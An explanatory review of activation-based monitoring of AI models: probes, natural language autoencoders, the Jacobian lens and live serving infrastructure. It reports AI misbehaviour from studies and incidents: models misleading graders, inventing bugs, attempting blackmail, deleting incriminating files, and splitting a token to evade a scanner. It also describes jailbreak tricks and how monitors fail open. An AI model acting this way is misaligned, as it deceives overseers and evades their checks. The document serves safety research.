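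Anthropic's cascade guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had got round earlier classifiers that read the prompt and the reply separately. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a question through a code file and told the model to put them together. Others had the model use harmless code words for chemicals, so that the reply looked innocent without the prompt. The new probe therefore scores the whole exchange, including the reply as the model writes it.

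Training is harder because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. With the ordinary penalty, that paragraph is labelled harmful in one example and safe in the other, so training pushes its score towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token matters less, and then weight the penalty at each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. Positions with low scores then add little to the penalty, so the opening paragraph can keep its low score. In a safe exchange, most of the penalty falls on the highest scores, which are the most likely to cause a false alarm. In live use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window so that the software has to store only one number.

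The probe reads every layer of the model, and versions that read fewer layers miss more attacks. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then decides whether to refuse using a weighted average of the two scores, which helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the refusal rate was 0.05%, which includes justified refusals as well as false alarms. The system used about one-fortieth as much computing power as a classifier that reads every exchange, and one-eighth as much as an earlier cascade of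 two language models.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight. Against the earlier cascade, which had no probe, attackers had found five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, they would find one or two in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence that the probe made the system harder to break, though the saving in computing power is much clearer.

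### Misuse by users and misbehaviour by agents

Both systems detect harmful requests from users, not misbehaviour by an agent. Anthropic's probe does read the model's output, but its training examples concern weapons. Developers could use the same methods to train a probe on examples of misbehaviour, as researchers have done for deception, although examples of serious misbehaviour are scarce.

A newer probe from the company Reflection AI covers long agent sessions, although its target is still misuse. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) split more than 52,000 agent conversations into about a million chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and had an AI judge label each one as harmful or harmless. The probe keeps a running summary of 128 numbers and updates it at each token. This works rather like a moving average,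 except that the probe learns how much of the old summary to keep. It scores users' requests and the model's assistance against separate thresholds, so it can flag a harmful request and then clear the model's refusal.

The researchers set the thresholds so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The probe caught 94.7% of harmful requests and 92.4% of harmful assistance. When the researchers set the thresholds to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, it caught 65.0% of harmful chunks.

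The probe's advantage over the text monitor is largely in finding where in a session the harm occurs. When the task was only to flag sessions that contained harm, the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. Kimi K3 also worked only from a written policy, whereas the probe was trained on a million labelled examples. This is not the equal comparison that Gao asks for, so the result does not show that activations contain more usable evidence than text. Locating the harm is still useful in an agent session, because the operator can block one step and let the rest continue. The probe's ability to do this depends on its labels as much as its design. When Alfano and colleagues trained the same probe with one label per session, it became slightly better at recognising harmful sessions but much worse at finding the harmful chunks within them.

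### Probes read just before a tool call

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes two probes that each make a prediction just before an agent acts. One predicts whether the next step requires a tool, and the other predicts whether the next tool call carries low, medium or high risk. Both use the model's activations, averaged over the last 32 tokens before the action. Tatsat and Shater work at the bank Barclays, where an agent's action might be a trade or a message to a client. They tested the probes on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using recorded agent sessions from a dataset published by Nvidia.

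In the main version, a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network, first translates the activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. The probes then read these features. People can inspect the features and give them names such as "usernames, passwords, authentication", which makes an alarm easier to investigate. But the translation loses information. On GPT-OSS, the first probe correctly judged whether a tool was needed in 75.3% of steps when it used the features and in 81.8% when it used the raw activations.

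This probe mainly detects honest errors. When Tatsat and Shater replayed sessions with GPT-OSS, the model failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. It also produced false alerts on the test data, predicting a tool call in 225 of the 966 steps that did not need one.

The risk probe was 90.3% accurate on GPT-OSS, only slightly better than the 88.8% that a monitor would have scored by always answering "low", since 876 of the 987 tool calls in the test were low-risk. The results for high-risk calls are more informative. The probe caught 49 of 69 and rated 17 of the 20 it missed as low-risk. A version using raw activations, tested on a slightly different sample, caught 64 of 83 and wrongly rated only eight other calls as high-risk. Neither version transferred well to a second benchmark, where they gave the correct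 risk level in 46.6% and 52.2% of cases. In one trading session, the probe gave an 84% probability of high risk to a step that only looked up account information.

The labels are a deeper limitation, because Tatsat and Shater assigned risk levels by matching tool names against keyword lists. Searches count as low-risk, writing a file as medium-risk, and sending an email or running a shell command as high-risk. A coding agent does much of its work through shell commands, and listing the contents of `build_old` would get the same high-risk label as deleting it. A probe trained on these labels can predict what kind of tool the model will call next, but checking the tool's name gives the same information as soon as the model has written the call.

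Predicting whether an agent is about to do something wrong is harder, and an ordinary training set can produce a probe that only appears to do this. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) tested a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on office tasks with prompt injections. The model obeyed the attacker in 141 cases and was exposed to the attack but did not obey in 99. Another 40 cases had no attack. Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the others. The probe raised an alarm before the unsafe action in all 141 cases, but it also raised one in all 99 cases where the model did not obey. It was detecting attacks, so its alarms revealed little about what the model would do next.

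Sinha then retrained the probe on attacked cases only, so it could not predict obedience just by detecting an attack. The new probe predicted obedience up to two steps before the action, with an AUROC of 0.853. A text classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.855 on the same cases, and the model scored 0.615 when asked to predict its own behaviour. In this setting, anyone with access to the text could therefore get the early warning without looking inside the model. Activations had a clearer advantage in detecting that an attack was present, and they remain useful when the monitor cannot see the original text.

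Both studies leave out the arguments of a tool call, which are the details the agent passes to the tool. In `rm -rf build_old`, the mistake is in the folder name, since the user might want a different folder deleted. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) cites work by Healy and colleagues that used internal states to identify wrong arguments as well as wrong tools. The 2026 paper treats as an open question whether a probe trained on ordinary mistakes can recognise a wrong action when an attacker is manipulating the agent.

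## Can internal activity be translated into words, and can the translation be trusted?

A probe tests for one thing, which somebody has to choose before training it. Probes were therefore no help with a fault that Anthropic found while developing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about sitting up at 3 a.m. drinking vodka, and the model replied entirely in Russian. A probe could have tested whether the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, but nobody had a reason to train one until they suspected that it was.

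Researchers have therefore built tools that describe activations without needing a question fixed in advance. Anthropic published two such tools in 2026, the natural language autoencoder and the Jacobian lens, which both give their results in words. Most of the evidence about them comes from Anthropic's tests on its own models.

### Dictionaries and question-answering models

The earlier approach is the sparse autoencoder, which Tatsat and Shater used to turn activations into features that people can name. It learns a set of features from the activations alone, so researchers don't have to choose them. They must then work out what each feature stands for, usually by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the set is fixed after training and can have unpredictable gaps. A concept that was rare in the training data may have no feature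 of its own.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. To train one, researchers need activations for which they already know the answers. The question can also act as a hint, since an oracle asked whether the model is treating the user as Russian can guess a plausible answer without using the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built some oracles, simply rewording the questions raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. One oracle, given an activation from a request about bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

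### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short English description, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the same information.

The verbalizer starts as a full copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and asks it to describe a list of numbers. The software replaces the numbers the model would normally look up for that token with the activation, and the verbalizer then writes its description.

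The reconstructor is a copy of the same model, cut off at the layer that the original activation came from. It processes the description inside a second fixed prompt, and the software takes the activation at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that this activation still has to be converted, because it is the state of a model that has just processed a prompt containing the description. A final step, also learned in training, converts it into an estimate of the original activation.

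Let h be the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. Training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and h as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes descriptions, and the training makes those that lead to a small error more likely in future. A further penalty stops it from drifting too far from its starting point.

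Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained. Guessing the average activation every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

Training from plain copies of the model failed because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained first on examples made with Claude Opus 4.5. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude what a language model would need to be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. Training on these answers gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer thus begins by imitating Claude's guesses about what happens inside a model, and the researchers acknowledge that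 this introduces unknown biases.

The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

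On five tests with known answers, the descriptions also became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On one test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five. The tests therefore show that the descriptions recover information from activations, but not that they add anything to a careful reading of the text.

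### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

For the Russian reply, descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian long before the model began to answer, and even before the word "vodka". The same thing happened in four other transcripts, with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is probably the most convincing of the audit cases, because the training examples are evidence that does not depend on the autoencoder.

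In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and had relied on its own result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A slower method, which traces how features influence an output, also suggested that the model had computed the answer in advance.

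The most important use of the tool was to look for unspoken evaluation awareness. The researchers had another model check the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. In the destructive-actions test, the model never said it suspected a test.

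Nobody can check these figures against what the model represented, so the researchers changed the conditions and checked whether the figures moved as expected. When they rewrote prompts from eleven test suites to look more like real use, the rate fell or stayed the same in every suite. But in a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the tool flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's own words did. Even tokens right next to a written statement about being tested produced descriptions that did not mention it. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model recognises one.

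The later audit of Claude Mythos Preview found that the model had used a macro in a program despite instructions not to, and added a line that read `No_macro_used=True`. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, but the model's output contained no such reasoning.

### A test with a known hidden motive

Real audits rarely have a known correct answer to check against, so Anthropic also used a model with a planted motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to believe that reward models, which score answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model exploited these biases and hid this. An automated auditor then had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour.

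Without access to the training data, auditors with the natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without it succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

This is a real improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The tool also did not help auditors find significantly more of the odd behaviours. The choice of layer mattered too. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned particular biases but never the reward model. An auditor of a new model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

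### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain false statements about the text, and that further training did not make these rarer. In one example, an autoencoder attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Most of the false statements were at least loosely related to the subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, a description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

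Statements about the general theme are more often true than those about names or quotations, and a statement that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once. The reconstructor can also be used to check statements, because deleting a true statement from a description usually worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. However, the difference is too noisy to determine whether an individual statement is true.

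All these rules come from statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors mainly want to know about the model's reasoning, and they have nothing to check descriptions of that against. A description such as "this feels like a constructed scenario" may report something in the activation, or the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, may have inferred that this would be a reasonable thing to think. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) questioned whether explanations from earlier tools of this kind represent the knowledge of the model under study at all. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce invented content, which suggests that the problem remains open. Anthropic reads descriptions for recurring themes and looks for independent evidence before relying on them.

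### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens produces single words instead of sentences and uses much less computation. Gurnee and colleagues built it by measuring how a small change in an activation affects what the model goes on to write (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

For each number in an activation, the software calculates how much a slight increase would change every number at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian. The table for a single text partly reflects how that text happens to use an idea, so the researchers average over many positions in 1,000 texts. If each activation has 8,000 numbers, the averaged table J has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns. To read an activation h, the software computes

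scores = W · norm(J h)

where norm is a rescaling step and W is the table that the model itself uses after its last layer to score every token in its vocabulary. The highest scores belong to the words that this activation tends, on average, to make the model more likely to write at some point. An older tool, the logit lens, does the same without J. It works well near the end of the model but less reliably in earlier layers.

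*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains why an average of rates of change should give a good readout. If the inputs to a function follow a bell curve, the function's average slope equals the slope of the straight line that fits it best. For x³ and a standard bell curve, both slopes are 3. If x can only be −1 or 1, the average slope is still 3, but the best line has a slope of 1. The lens is an approximation that becomes less accurate as activations depart from a bell curve.

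Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the blackmail test, in which the model could read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. While the model was still processing the emails, the lens's top words included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

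A list of words does not show how the words are related. In the blackmail test, "fake" seems to refer to the situation, while in the software case it refers to the bug the model was about to invent. With the rigged calculator, "hiding" appeared before the wrong result came back. The researchers attribute this to the instructions, which described the calculator's output as hidden from the user. An alarm triggered by "fake" or "hiding" would go off in all three cases.

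### How well the lens holds up

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing the internal activity behind the lens's words would change the model's answers. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the part of the activation that corresponded to "Soccer" with the part for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

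The researchers then split the model's full representation of each concept into the part that the lens can read and the remainder. The readable part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder worked in 5%. So the lens reads a small share of the activity, but that share has a large influence on what the model can put into words. The lens might therefore miss a harmful habit that runs outside this share. In a separate experiment on facts about numbers, none of 48 standard-strength swaps produced the intended answer.

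The lens agrees fairly well with the natural language autoencoder. A score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" separated the moments that the autoencoder had flagged for evaluation awareness from others with an AUROC of 0.853. But the two tools could both be wrong. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested the lens on a more definite target, a marker that the model in the study sometimes outputs. With Anthropic's word list, the lens had a median AUROC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, barely better than guessing. A longer word list raised this to 0.717. On one of the benchmarks, the lens scored 0.821 with the longer list, while an activation oracle scored 0.562.

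The tools also give different results for the Russian reply. An automated investigator using the lens found no sign of Russian before the word "vodka", but the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned it from the start. The lens may have missed it, or the verbalizer may have inferred it. The model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the autoencoder was probably detecting something real.

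Attempts to reproduce the lens results on other models have had mixed success. *J-Lens*, a report of a failed replication, found that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The replication may have failed because these models are small and old. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* notes that researchers have reproduced many of the key results on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger open-weight model.

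In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the original lens gives mostly meaningless words. *R-lens* changes how the software calculates the rates of change, so that fewer errors build up on the way back from the final layer. In one example, where a model had to name the capital of the country where sushi originated, the new version showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the original did not show it until layer 14. The original lens was therefore missing some of the meaningful content in early layers.

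In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) extended this with the J++ lens, described in *Circuits Updates*. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters and calculate a separate Jacobian for each cluster. They then combine the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the noisy ones. The result is still one table per layer, so it takes no more computation to use than the original. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, although Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

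### Suppressing a concept to see what changes

A readout can be accurate and still have nothing to do with how the model behaves. Researchers can test for a connection by suppressing the concept inside the model and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such an experiment on evaluation awareness. In 100 test scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, its responses mentioned suspicion of a test more than 80% of the time, and it never misbehaved. To find out whether the good behaviour depended on the suspicion, the researchers collected 14 directions in the activations that might represent that suspicion. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers took the activations for a statement that the AI was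 being tested and subtracted those for a statement that it was having a conversation.

Suppressing a direction v means replacing each activation h with h − cv, where c sets the strength. If c is too small, nothing happens, and if c is too large, the model writes gibberish. The researchers adjusted c by trial and error and left out garbled responses.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it start misbehaving, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. In one scenario, it deleted files that would have incriminated it. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the misbehaviour. Even at its worst, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without any intervention.

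The effect varied between tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic also could not rule out that some directions combine evaluation awareness with something else, such as a concern for ethics. Suppressing such a direction would cause misbehaviour even if recognising the test had no influence on behaviour.

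Gurnee and colleagues later applied the same idea with the Jacobian lens. During the blackmail test, they removed the directions for about 30 words, including "fake", "simulation" and "benchmark", from Sonnet 4.5. The model then said it was in a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%), up from 0. In most of the other responses, it still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

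Both experiments suggest that recognising a test accounts for some of the model's good behaviour but not most of it. Neither measures how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the scenarios were built to be tempting and the intervention puts the model in a state it would not normally reach. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this distinction has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

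### Computing cost and practical use

The tools need very different amounts of computation. The table gives rough figures for reading one token at one layer in a model with 8,000 numbers per activation, 50 billion weights and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The model itself needs about 50 billion multiplications to process a token.

| Tool | Multiplications per token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 8,000 | A score for one property |
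| Jacobian lens, 100 chosen words | 800,000 | A score for each word |
| Jacobian lens, whole vocabulary | 1.3 billion | A ranked list of words |
| Sparse autoencoder, 1 million features | 8 billion | The few features that are active |
| Activation oracle, 20-token answer | 1 trillion | An answer to one question |
| Natural language autoencoder | 25 trillion | A description of about 500 tokens |

Of the tools that produce words, only the Jacobian lens needs little enough computation to run on every token of a live agent. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of running it in production, found that it adds almost no overhead while a model is generating text, provided that the word list is small. A lens with a fixed word list works like a set of ready-made probes. It needs no labelled examples, but it reports only the words that somebody thought to include. It would also raise false alarms,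 for instance when a user discusses a novel and "fictional" scores highly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens to choose transcripts for closer review, but they do not regard it as sufficient on its own.

The natural language autoencoder is too slow to describe every token of a long transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and many agent sessions are longer. Training one also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. During live monitoring, an operator could at most apply it to a few tokens that a lighter-weight monitor had flagged. It is better suited to audits before release, when researchers have time to follow up a lead by searching the training data, changing the prompt or suppressing a concept.

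It could also help investigators after an incident, if they can run the session through the model again. If a coding agent has deleted `build_old`, they could generate descriptions of the model's internal activity at just the 200 tokens before the command. That would produce about 100,000 tokens of text, which another model could search. If many of the descriptions mentioned customer data, the investigators would have reason to suspect that the agent had registered what was in the folder. They would still need other evidence, since the verbalizer might have inferred the customer data from the same file names.

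## What does it take to run internal monitoring on live agents?

A probe that works well on recorded sessions still has to be connected to the servers where agents run. The operator needs access to the activations and software that finds the right ones while many users share a processor. The operator also needs a rule for what happens when the probe is slow or broken, and someone has to keep the probe valid as the model changes. The monitor must also cover the agents that cause trouble. OpenAI says the monitoring it now runs would have caught the early activity in the Hugging Face break-in, but it was not running on those agents.

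### Access to activations

Customers who use a model through an API cannot see its activations, so they have to trust the provider to run any check that uses them. The provider could run probes and return a score with each reply, but it might not want to, because anyone who sees the scores can keep rewording a request until the score drops.

Companies that run an open-weight model on their own hardware are allowed to read its internal states but still face an engineering problem. They usually serve the model with an engine such as vLLM, an open-source program that shares processors among many requests. According to *Undercurrent*, a paper published in November 2026, the standard extension points of such engines expose only the final scores for the next token. To read the intermediate layers, an operator has to attach hooks, which are pieces of code that run whenever a layer finishes. The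 paper describes an open-source library of the same name that does this, but users have to supply their own trained probes.

### Finding the right activations in a shared server

Serving one request at a time would leave most of a processor idle, so engines use continuous batching. At each step, the engine gathers tokens from many requests and puts them through the model together. Some of the resulting rows of numbers belong to prompts that the model is still processing in chunks, and others to replies that it is generating one token at a time. Requests join and leave at every step. In this example, request C finishes after the first step and request D takes its place.

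| Rows | First step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Request A, tokens 0–3 | Request A, tokens 4–7 |
| 4 | Request B, token 812 | Request B, token 813 |
| 5 | Request C, token 57 | Request D, token 0 |
| 6–7 | Empty | Request D, tokens 1–2 |

A monitor that assumed row 5 still belonged to C would attribute D's activations to C. Undercurrent therefore recomputes the mapping at every step from the engine's schedule. If the engine has already processed c tokens of a request, the first of that request's rows is token c, the next is c + 1, and so on. The model wrote any token whose position is at least the length of the prompt. This distinction matters because a probe trained on the last token of a prompt may give meaningless scores elsewhere.

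The hook can also capture the wrong quantity. For Llama-type models, vLLM saves time by postponing the addition that updates the residual stream. Each layer returns two lists, the output of its MLP and the residual stream so far, and the next layer adds them. A simple hook would take only the first list. Since both lists have the same length, the probe would produce scores without an error, but from data it was never trained on. Undercurrent adds the two lists and stops with an error if a layer returns anything it does not recognise.

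This depends on undocumented details of vLLM that its developers could change at any time. The library checks that it is running with a vLLM version it was tested on. Unless the operator overrides the check, it also will not run when a model is spread over several worker processes, as the largest models usually must be. The library is at version 0.1.0, though the paper's title calls it "production-grade", and its automated tests of the vLLM connection use a stand-in for the part that runs the model.

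### Stopping the agent or only observing it

An inline probe runs while the engine waits, so it can stop the reply before the model writes much more. An asynchronous probe processes copies of the activations separately, so it doesn't delay the reply.

The delay that an inline probe adds to each step is approximately

m × (t_c + t_p)

where m is the number of activations it reads, t_c is the time to copy one out and t_p is the time to score it. Suppose both take 0.1 milliseconds and the model needs 20 milliseconds per token. Reading one layer adds 0.2 milliseconds, or 1%, but reading 60 layers separately adds 12 milliseconds, or 60%. On a prompt of 100,000 tokens, scoring a single layer one token at a time would take 20 seconds. The 8,000 multiplications are a small part of this, and an operator can avoid much of the delay by scoring many tokens together on the processor that already holds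 them.

An asynchronous probe that is too slow loses data instead. Undercurrent gives each asynchronous probe a queue that holds 32 activations and by default discards the oldest when the queue is full. If the model generates 50 tokens a second and the probe can score 40, the queue fills in about three seconds. After that, the probe misses one token in five. The library counts the discarded activations, and an operator should treat them as unmonitored activity.

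Even an inline probe cannot stop vLLM instantly. The engine schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model produces at least one more token, and sometimes a few more under heavy load. In a chat, the user may already have seen those tokens. With a coding agent, they do no harm as long as the harness waits for the probe's result before running the command. An asynchronous probe could also protect files this way. Slow checks are therefore more practical for agents than for chat, if the server can send the result to the harness.

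### When the monitor itself fails

A probe can crash or take too long, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens when it does. In the paper's example, the engine ends the reply if a safety probe takes longer than 250 milliseconds. Engineers call this failing closed, while a monitor that fails open lets the model continue. The paper recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety checks where unchecked output would be worse than an incomplete reply.

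Both choices are risky for an agent. If the monitor fails open, anyone who can overload it can disable it, and the session may look normal afterwards. If it fails closed, a fault in one probe can halt every agent in the company, perhaps leaving a database half converted. Stopping is only safe if the agent's work can be left unfinished. In vLLM, waiting for one slow probe also holds up every other request in the batch. The library includes a warning to operators about this and advice against using such timed waits on busy servers.

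A probe that times out at every token would add 250 milliseconds each time. After five failures in a row, Undercurrent records a warning and stops applying both the time limit and the fallback. A probe that the operator had set to fail closed then no longer ends replies when it is late. Somebody has to respond to the warning quickly, or the safety check will not work as its settings suggest.

### Storing the data and keeping the probe valid

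Few operators could keep all the activations. At two bytes per number, the residual stream of a 100,000-token session takes up 96 gigabytes in a model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per token at each layer. One layer takes up 1.6 gigabytes, while a single probe's scores for the whole session fit in less than half a megabyte. It is usually enough to keep the scores, the text and the exact version of the model that produced it, because investigators can then recompute the activations by running the text through the model again.

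Stored activations need the same protection as the text, because tools such as the natural language autoencoder can use them to recover some of what a user wrote. Undercurrent's logs record the size and type of each list of numbers but not its contents. By default, the library removes the prompt text from reports it sends to another system.

A probe's weights are fitted to one version of one model. Suppose a probe scores harmful tokens at 6 and safe ones at −2, a gap of 8. After an update, the model may encode the same property in a different direction. If the new direction is at an angle θ to the old one and nothing else has changed, the gap shrinks to 8 cos θ. At 60 degrees the gap is 4, so safe tokens still score −2 but harmful ones score only 2. At 90 degrees the probe cannot distinguish them. The operator therefore has to run the labelled examples through the new model, refit the probe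 and choose a new threshold.

Many old examples of misuse remain useful when the model changes, because users' requests don't change much. Examples of misbehaviour go out of date faster, because they come from the old model's own sessions and the new model may misbehave in other ways. Operators should also repeat the tests after software updates, because a hook may start to capture a different quantity in a new version of the serving engine.

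### Following a task across calls and sub-agents

Undercurrent gives each request its own copy of the probe, so one user's data cannot affect another user's score. But an agent that makes 300 tool calls sends the model about 300 requests, and a probe that keeps a running score would restart with each one. If the server reuses its cache, it does not recompute the earlier tokens, so the new copy of the probe never receives their activations. The operator therefore has to save the scores under a session identifier and combine them elsewhere. For sub-agents, the record must also show which agent started which.

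OpenAI faced the same problem in external monitoring after a model built for very long tasks misbehaved during internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable alone. The model had written that it was doing this to get round the scanner, but the scanner checked only for the token.

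OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole session. This monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One missed case was a command that would have tried to kill every process the agent was allowed to kill, but it timed out before it ran. The timeout was luck, so the low rating may reflect the outcome more than the danger of the action.

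### OpenAI's layered monitoring

In the layered system OpenAI described in October 2026, activation probes check every token the model writes. Each of the three automated layers after them handles fewer cases than the layer before, so it can spend more time and computing power on each case.

The alternative is to have a language model read everything. Goodfire, which sells a competing approach, calls this slow and prohibitively expensive. The volume can be very large. The 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's investigation would come to nearly a trillion tokens at only 2,000 tokens each. But OpenAI uses models to read all of Astra's customer traffic that involves tool use, so the cost is not prohibitive for everyone, and Goodfire's description is probably too strong.

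Misses also accumulate when layers run in sequence. If each of four layers examines only what the previous one passes on, and each passes on 90% of the real problems it receives, about 66% (0.9⁴) reach a human. A reviewing model that also reads a random sample of the traffic the probes didn't flag can catch some of the problems they miss and shows how often they miss them. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors.

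Earlier in 2026, when GPT-5.4 Thinking was its main monitor, OpenAI reported that agents in internal coding sessions had encoded commands so that monitors would not recognise them, called other copies of themselves to get round restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. Some had tried to inject instructions into the user's side of the conversation. In one case, an automated loop had asked the model for the time hundreds of times, and the model began replying with orders to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. It had found no sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

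That monitor read the agent's full conversation, including its reasoning and tool calls, so these findings are evidence for external monitoring. They do not show how much the probes have added since. To measure that, OpenAI would have to count the confirmed cases that the probes flagged but a reviewing model given the same text missed.

### Anthropic's production monitors

Anthropic also monitors its models' internal states on live traffic, using probes for weapons requests and prompt injection as well as tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team has moved away from working mainly towards a full explanation of how neural networks operate. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitoring for misbehaviour that a model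 doesn't put into words.

One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is the growing number of incidents in which investigators need to know what the model was computing when it acted. Even so, the team says its text-based tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Its own tests support this, since the tools' descriptions often contained invented details.

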